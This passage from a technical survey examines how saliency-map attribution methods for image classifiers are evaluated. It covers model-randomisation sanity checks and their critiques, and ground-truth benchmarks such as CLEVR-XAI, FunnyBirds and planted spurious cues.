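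Researchers have also used the images in work unrelated to maps. *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization* (2020) used BAM's control over which objects appear in which scenes to create datasets with different amounts of bias, then tested a way to make networks depend less on that bias. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) accordingly lists BAM among fairness datasets, although BAM contains no sensitive attributes such as sex or race.

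## Whether a map changes when the model is randomised

BAM needs several trained networks and a dataset built for the purpose. A cheaper test needs one trained network and a damaged copy of it. The researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, makes a new map for the same image, and compares it with the old one. Adebayo and colleagues built their "sanity checks" on this idea. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

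1. A map that explains a trained network has to depend on what the network has learned.
2. The weights hold what it has learned, so random weights destroy it.
3. A map that explains the network should therefore change substantially when random numbers replace the weights.
4. The maps of some popular methods hardly change.
5. These methods therefore can't help with tasks that depend on the model, such as finding out why it makes mistakes.

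The argument needs no ground truth for any image, because it only compares a method's maps with each other.

### How the tests work

In **cascading randomisation**, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's layers in order, from the layer that produces the logits down towards the pixels, and made a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They also randomised each layer on its own while keeping the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

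Their **label randomisation test** shuffles the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights. They trained a second network on the shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This test takes much longer than the others. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming, because memorising shuffled labels requires long training and specially chosen settings.

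Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations of the pixel scores, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and the average similarity on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

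### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes, but the digit still stands out |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but the signs become unrelated | Digit stays visible, but the signs change |

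Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also fails. For example, with a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same picture of the bones after all the weights were randomised.

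*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled this output, and their maps also hardly changed when the model was randomised.

However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how the maps are compared. Its maps for Inception v3, measured by structural similarity, stayed about as close to the originals after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed.

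### Why untrained networks draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. If $a$ is 1 where the ReLU lets a value through and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,j}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{k,l}$$

The gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. In an evenly coloured area, either all nine are active or none is, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, only some are active, so the value changes and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

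Guided Backpropagation goes further and partly copies the image. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, its map is approximately the image itself, up to scale. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 1 and 0. A hidden unit is active only if its weights point in broadly the same direction as the image. Suppose four units are active, two with weights (1, 1) and two with (1, −1). In each pair, one unit raises the logit and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals and keeps (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the image. New random weights above these units change which units it discards, but with many units the sum still points towards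 the image.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a wider group of methods ignores the later layers, including excitation backpropagation and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. Among the methods they tested that replace the gradient with another rule, only DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, did not ignore the later layers.

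For the positive-only methods, the cause is that each layer mixes relevance between units. Suppose all the relevance for "cat" starts on one unit and all the relevance for "dog" on another. At each layer, a unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit below it and one third to that unit's neighbour. After one layer, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog". After five layers, they are 0.502 and 0.498 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", so the two maps are almost the same, which negative contributions could have prevented.

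Sixt and colleagues found that, in an intact VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical, even though the two logits come from different weights in the last layer. This is stronger evidence against a method than failing a randomisation test, because the network hasn't been randomised.

### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent, in *A Note about*. They were replying to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the sanity checks. That paper had found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the maps of trained and randomised networks on handwritten digits.

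Sundararajan and Taly traced this result to two choices. One was to count the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. If 80% of the pixels tie at zero in both maps, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.98 even when the other scores are unrelated. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised.

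The other choice was to drop the signs of the attributions. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. Some strokes of a figure 8 that had counted for the prediction counted against it after randomisation, and others changed the opposite way.

The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the pixel values. The map of a random network is roughly the image times random numbers, and the absolute values of two such products have an average correlation of 0.42 on these digits because bright strokes tend to get large scores in both.

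The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs, and confirms that the signed correlation drops to about zero almost at once. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after they had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The two groups therefore agree on most of the numbers but disagree about whether to judge the scores or the picture. The signed scores change completely, but a heatmap of absolute values looks much the same for the trained and randomised networks, so someone who sees only the heatmap learns little about the weights.

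The usual display also hides a change in the size of the scores. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, and Sundararajan and Taly found that this sum approached zero as they randomised the network. Rescaling every map to the same range of colours makes the random network's weak scores look as strong as the original ones.

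### When the correct map should stay the same

Premise 3 fails if the trained and the random network depend on the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this is likely for handwritten digits. The digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a correct map of a random network may too. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show a single object in the centre. The same objection applies to shuffled labels, because a network that memorises these images can still only use the digits.

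They propose averaging the change over several tasks that could include the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(A(x;M_t) - A(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $A(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The tasks were designed so that the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, a rectangle or circle sometimes appeared beside the digit, and one network was trained to classify the digit and another to classify the shape.

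A test with photographs placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side. One, such as an espresso, came from five classes that determined the label, and the other, such as a baboon, came from five classes that didn't affect it. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained but highlighted both pictures when it was random, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

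Yona and Greenfeld's result refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps are independent of the model, but they judged the maps by eye, and a visible difference can still be too small for the change in the model. In Li and colleagues' results on BAM-style images, Guided Backpropagation's average score for an object fell by less than half when the object stopped mattering, while the gradient's score fell by almost four fifths. Yona and Greenfeld's result also doesn't address the finding that methods like Guided Backpropagation can give two classes the same map.

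How much a map changes also depends on the network's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored this change by eye for three object detectors. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable. A simpler explanation for its high score, which they also mention, is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this detector.

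### What survives above a trained layer

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a related objection to cascading randomisation. While the upper layers are random and the lower ones are still trained, the network has the form

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the trained part and $g$ the random part. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, such as one in a smooth stretch of lake, then no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation, so the two maps should have something in common.

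Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every one in the other. The new weights are random with a mean of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's is at least as large is no more than

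$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

The theorem covers only a single unit, but Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in whole networks. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, relevance maps still showed faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and still showed little relevance for grass and water.

Residual networks such as ResNet-34 preserve even more, because skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged. Randomising one convolutional layer in the last block left the network's logits strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

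These arguments are weaker when every layer is random, because no trained part remains. But an untrained convolutional network still responds to edges, so a faithful map may show the object's outline, as Adebayo and colleagues' own analysis of the small network implies.

### Random noise gets the best score

All the similarity measures reward noise. Structural similarity between corresponding patches of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

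$$\text{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $m$ compares the average brightness of the two patches and is never larger than 1. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, the expected size of this score is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

$$\frac{c}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

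For maps that run from 0 to 1, the usual value of $c$ is 0.0009. Uniform random numbers have a variance of 1/12, so two maps made of them would score at most about 0.005. A method that ignores the network and draws new random numbers each time would therefore do almost perfectly on the randomisation test. In the supplement to the 2022 version, Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. In their calibration, Adebayo and colleagues found near-zero similarity between gradient maps and noise. They were reassured that a high score means something, but the result also shows that noise passes the test.

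This favours the gradient, which in deep networks varies almost at random from one pixel to the next, and puts smooth maps at a disadvantage. That may be why Grad-CAM looked so stable under structural similarity.

Binder and colleagues had set out to explain why occlusion tests contradict the randomisation test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one region at a time, and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. The contradiction doesn't show which test is wrong, since occlusion tests are themselves biased towards smooth maps. Zheng and colleagues argue that both results arise when a map resembles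 the image's main features. Such a map changes little when the model is randomised, and it also marks regions whose loss affects the classifier.

A method can also pass the randomisation test because of how it is built. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative one. In a randomised network, every class is equally likely to meet this condition. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, well under 1% of the pixels should survive, leaving the map almost blank. This filtering may also remove irrelevant edges from a trained network's map, but the randomised network's map would be almost blank even if it didn't.

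### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced two new versions of the randomisation test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, as SmoothGrad does, and randomises the network from the bottom up. On this version, gradient methods scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only part of the differences between methods.

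The efficient version makes just two maps, one for the trained network and one for a fully random network. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

A higher $q$ counts as better, on the reasoning that a map of a random network should be more disordered. If 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and $q$ is about 3.3.

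A method that always draws random numbers should get a $q$ of about zero, which closes the loophole that Binder and colleagues found. The random map scored lower than on the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation still scored slightly below it. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result.

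The entropy test ignores where the scores are, so $q$ would be zero if the highlights moved from a cat to a sofa without changing their values. It may also penalise noisy maps, which the original test favoured. A gradient map, for example, is noisy to begin with, so its entropy has less room to rise.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether scores and rankings held steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, but the best score was only 0.74 out of 1, and many of the differences were small. Every attribution method changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so they conclude that all of them pass if the map only has to respond to the weights.

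*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the original test to a method that explains how far apart a network places two inputs, randomising four layers in different orders. Randomising any one of the first three layers alone produced a map whose correlation with the original was about 0.1, but randomising only the fourth gave a correlation of 0.92. The method may be insensitive to the fourth layer, or that layer may have little effect on the output. Measuring how much the output changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

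### What a pass or a fail licenses

Failing this test is informative when randomising that part of the network changes which pixels the output depends on. Suppose an engineer sees the printed cross as clearly in a Guided Backpropagation map of an untrained network as in one of the hospital's pneumonia classifier. The cross has sharp edges, so it would appear whether or not the classifier relied on it, and the map isn't evidence that it does. The classifier may still use the cross, so this doesn't prove the map wrong. Before rejecting the method, the engineer should compare signed scores and try images in which the two networks should depend on different things.

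Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image classifier from the top down and found that the correlation with its original maps fell below 0.5. The paper presents this result in support of the claim that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result doesn't show that the model relies on those regions.

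A map must depend on a trained network's weights to explain that network, but it can depend on them and still be wrong. If a method passes the randomisation test and all its maps are then reversed, so that the lowest-scoring pixel becomes the highest, the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks stays the same. The test therefore gives the same score to a method that ranks pixels by importance and to one that ranks them in the opposite order. For the same reason, a larger change after randomisation does not show that one method is better than another.

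## Synthetic images and planted cues

To find out whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need to know what the trained network relies on. One way is to design its training data. Some researchers render synthetic images in which only certain objects determine the answer. Others plant a cue in ordinary photographs and make it an easy way, or the only way, to predict the label.

### Questions about rendered scenes

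Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a test of attribution maps from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is the set of pixels that the sphere covers. A different question about the same scene can have a different ground truth, so a map that always highlights the most conspicuous object does badly.

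They rendered 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 complex ones that compare, relate or count objects. The network, trained on the original CLEVR images, answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The test alters neither the network nor the images, so it avoids the problem of half-erased photographs.

Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls on the target, the same calculation as in the energy-based pointing game. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. The table shows averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large targets have at least 1,000 pixels.

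| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on target, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
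| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients assigned almost none of its score to the empty background, but more than a quarter to objects the question wasn't about. The plain gradient ranked second to last overall but third on large targets, so the ranking depends partly on target size.

Complex questions have no single obvious ground-truth region, so Arras and colleagues defined several. The narrowest contains only objects uniquely identified in the question, such as "the small brown sphere". A wider one contains every object selected at any step of the question. Relevance propagation put 82% of its score in the narrowest region and 91% in the wider one, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

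These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored highest on the benchmark itself. With the black baseline that its inventors recommend, Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27. For most methods, the best way to combine the three colour channels also squared the scores, which gives more weight to a map's peaks. If a map spreads 75% of its score evenly over the target and 25% evenly over another object of the same size, squaring raises the target's share to 90%. Grad-CAM has no colour channels to combine, so it didn't get this boost. However, squaring doesn't change the order of pixels, and Grad-CAM was also last on rank accuracy.

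The network's design probably contributed to Grad-CAM's result. The question enters the computation only after the last convolutional layer, so the activation maps are the same for every question about a scene. The question can affect Grad-CAM's output only through the channel weights, and each weight applies to the whole image. If a channel responds to anything shiny, Grad-CAM can't give it a higher weight at one shiny object than at another.

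The results conflict with the sanity checks, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction a map is meant to explain. The tests may instead measure different properties of a method. The version of relevance propagation that scored best passes back only positive contributions in the hidden layers, like the methods that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore a network's later layers. Those methods gave nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" because only the chosen class differed. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question also changes the activations inside the network, so even a method that ignores the last layers may find the right object.

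### Equally accurate models can use different features

All these scores assume that the network uses the target object to answer the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object. Relevance propagation's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, and they took this similarity as evidence that the network uses the target whatever the question. But a small patch of the object is enough to identify its colour, so the check can't show how much of the object the network uses. They also acknowledge that shadows, which lie outside the ground-truth region, could help with questions about shape.

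This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate on the same data while relying on different features. They can do so because an image often contains more information than a network needs.

Suppose a network must tell squares from circles and triangles, as in Domeniconi and colleagues' shapes dataset, and recognises a square by its corners. The square measures 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 pixels), and the network uses a 5 by 5 block at each corner (100 pixels). A perfectly faithful map scores those 100 pixels 1 and everything else 0. Its mass accuracy is 1, but its intersection over union with the square is 0.06 and its cosine similarity is 0.25. Its rank accuracy could also be as low as 0.06, because the other 1,500 of the top 1,600 places go to pixels tied at zero, which may all lie outside the square. A map that scored every pixel in the square 1 and everything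 else 0 would get 1 on all four measures, even though the network uses only the corners.

The effect is just as troublesome when the alternative cues are whole objects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was right 97% of the time on backgrounds without animals, so they treated the background as the ground truth. That accuracy shows that the network can classify from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could be highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, or on both together, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

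### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) remove a feature and measure how the trained network responds, rather than deciding in advance which features it should use. Their images show cartoon-like birds with a neutral body and five removable parts. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings can form 2,592 different birds, and they chose 50 of these at random as species. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

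Since they render each scene, they can produce the same picture without the beak, showing whatever was behind it. They also removed parts at random from half of the training images and counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct. A bird without a beak is therefore familiar to the network, unlike a photograph with a region blacked out.

The importance of a part is the fall in the logit of the bird's species when that part is gone.

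The **single deletion** test adds up a map's scores within each part, then compares the ranking of the parts by these totals with their ranking by how much the logit falls when each part is removed. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation. Suppose that removing the tail, wings, beak, feet and eyes lowers the logit by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and that the map's totals for them are 4, 5, 1, 2 and 0.5. The map swaps two neighbouring pairs, so the correlation is 0.8 and the score is 0.9.

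Other tests require a list of important parts, which Hesse and colleagues obtain by keeping the parts whose share of the map's total exceeds a threshold. They then check the following:

- whether the prediction survives when only the listed parts remain;
- whether it changes when the listed parts are removed;
- whether the list includes parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%;
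- whether the list covers a set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

The last of these, the **controlled synthetic data check**, allows for the Rashomon effect by accepting any set of parts that is enough to identify the species, so it can pass a map that is wrong about the network. If the tail and wings identify a species, and so do the beak, eyes and feet, a map that highlights the beak, eyes and feet gets a full score even when the network uses only the tail and wings. Removing the highlighted parts would expose the mistake, because the prediction wouldn't change.

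A final test, **target sensitivity**, uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more of its score to the parts that species shares with the bird.

Hesse and colleagues combined these results into one average per method. The table gives that average and the single deletion score for three networks, one of them a vision transformer.

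| Method | Single deletion, VGG-16 | Single deletion, ResNet-50 | Single deletion, transformer | Average, VGG-16 | Average, ResNet-50 | Average, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

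Grad-CAM, which did very badly on CLEVR-XAI, had the highest average here with VGG-16. Its lead over Integrated Gradients was too small to be meaningful, because averages moved by up to 0.04 when the researchers retrained a network. With ResNet-50 it fell well behind Integrated Gradients, and with the transformer its target sensitivity was 0.48, about chance level. LIME averaged only about 0.3, because Hesse and colleagues treated its maps as lists of important pixels and gave it zero on the tests that need degrees of importance. On the tests that need only a list, it did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

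Every method was weak on single deletion. The best score, RISE's 0.79 with the transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58 over just five parts. Most methods could identify the parts that mattered but not rank them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, or that a single number per part may be too simple to describe the network.

### What removal assumes about importance

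Removing parts resolves the Rashomon objection because the answer key comes from the network under test. If one network recognises a species by its tail and another by its beak, removing the tail affects only the first, so the two networks get different keys. However, the key now depends on defining a part's importance as the effect of removing it while all the others stay.

The table compares this definition with two others for three invented networks that use a bird's beak and tail. Each network's logit is 10 when both parts are present and 0 when neither is. Each entry gives the importance of a single part, which is the same for the beak and the tail.

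| How the network works | Fall when the part is removed | Rise when the part is added to a bare body | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part adds 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both parts are needed | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The definitions agree only when the parts contribute separately. If either part is enough, as in the deletion test with two printed crosses, the key gives both a zero, and a map that highlights them counts as wrong. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, and that real networks may not work this way. They reply that attribution maps make the same simplification, since a map has only one score for each feature. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a test, but it doesn't settle what that score should be.

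Bird parts are probably often redundant in this dataset. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, the chance that another species matches a bird in everything except its tail is about 14%, and in everything except its eyes about 4%. An ideal classifier would therefore usually be just as sure of the species with any one part missing. The logit may still fall, and the key records by how much, but the fall is weak evidence that the network needed the part.

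The method with the highest average on the benchmark also fits the definition. It was BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the results, and it averaged 0.90 when Hesse and colleagues used its own patch scores as the map. They suggest that it scored well because it processes pixels more independently than other networks do. An occlusion method that removed exactly one part at a time and revealed the true background behind it would get a perfect single deletion score by construction.

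### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended part removal to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and dropped three species that had become indistinguishable from others, leaving 47. A ResNet-50 reached an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall). The table shows how closely six methods matched the effects of removing parts. Similarity measures the overlap between the map and the key. The area under the curve measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Divergence measures distance from the key, so lower is better.

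| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last on similarity and first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and SHAP divided the image into patches that separated the bird from the background, so they easily kept their scores on the bird. They still distributed those scores incorrectly among its parts. The differences in similarity are too small to rank the methods, since the standard deviation for the three gradient-based methods was about 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation is about 0.49 for similarity scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.38. Most maps must therefore have matched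 the key either very well or hardly at all, with few scoring near the average.

Removing a part is also less natural in silhouettes. In a full rendering, removing the eyes reveals the head behind them. In silhouettes, the researchers set the part's pixels to black, which for the eyes would leave holes in the head.

Their benchmark for tables of numbers shows how much the ranking of methods can depend on the definition of importance. They "remove" a number by lowering it by one hundredth of its range, then record the change in the output. For such a small step, that change is nearly proportional to the gradient. As expected, the gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 on similarity, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and LIME 0.56. If they had set each number to zero instead, the ground truth would have been different and the gradient might not have scored highest.

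### A cue the model has to use

Zhou and colleagues deal with the Rashomon effect by making the alternatives useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, keeping each label with probability $r$ and switching it otherwise. A classifier that looks only at the bird can then expect to be right no more often than

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the bird carries no information about the label. They then added a cue, such as a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits, to every image with a positive label. A network that is right 95% of the time must be using the cue, because no other feature could reliably raise its accuracy above 50%.

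The ground truth is the whole region where a cue may appear, even in images without the cue, because a network can treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class. A map that highlights the empty region is then correct. Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM and the birds on skies for overlooking this possibility.

Researchers trained 100 networks, each with one of five cues: a watermark, a blurred edge, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. For the roughly 70 networks that reached 95% accuracy, they measured the share of the map's total absolute attribution that fell within the cue's region, expecting it to be close to 100%. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a uniform map would have scored 40%. Maps also revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

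A second experiment tracked the networks through training. As a network became more accurate, it had to rely more on the cue, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear matching rise. Making the cues fainter didn't change how much a network relied on them, yet SHAP was worse at finding faint watermarks than bold ones, even though people most need a map when a cue is hard to see.

The target of 100% is somewhat too strict, because the guarantee concerns accuracy, while most maps explain a logit. Suppose the watermark shifts the logit by 10 and the bird's plumage shifts it by 2 in either direction. The watermark always determines the prediction, but a faithful map would still give the plumage a sixth of the total. Features outside the region can also help a network detect the cue. For example, a network may compare the centre of a photograph with its surroundings to judge whether the centre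 has been dimmed. The brightness of the surroundings is not associated with the label but helps the network detect the dimming, so it is a suppressor. Zhou and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that nothing outside the region can contribute to high performance. Neither point seems likely to account for all of the missing 31%, and a network can detect a watermark without using its surroundings.

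Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real model, by training a model that must rely on a known feature and checking whether the method finds that feature. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays by shuffling the labels and then printing a cross on the images labelled positive. A method that missed the cross in this test would be a poor choice for checking whether the real classifier relies on one.

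### Cues that nobody has mentioned

In practice the engineer doesn't know there is a cross to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

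This check shows that the network uses the cue, but not that it uses only the cue. The answer key nevertheless assigns all the importance to the cue. The table gives the structural similarity between that key and the maps of tagged images.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
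| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can reveal a visible cue to someone who already suspects it, but are prone to false alarms. The dog photographs support the claim about false alarms better than the claim about visible cues. The gradient's maps matched the key more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it used it, and for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients the two scores were almost equal. The use of structural similarity may partly explain these scores, since a small tag leaves most of the key black and any mostly dark map will resemble it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

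For an unsuspected cue, they compared the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the cue. With Guided Backpropagation on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75, so the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. For the other three methods, it was between 0.35 and 0.39. Those maps differed more, but two sound networks can also produce different maps, and an engineer can't tell from the difference what to look for. The methods aren't necessarily at fault, because an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, and even a perfectly faithful map of it may not reveal the problem.

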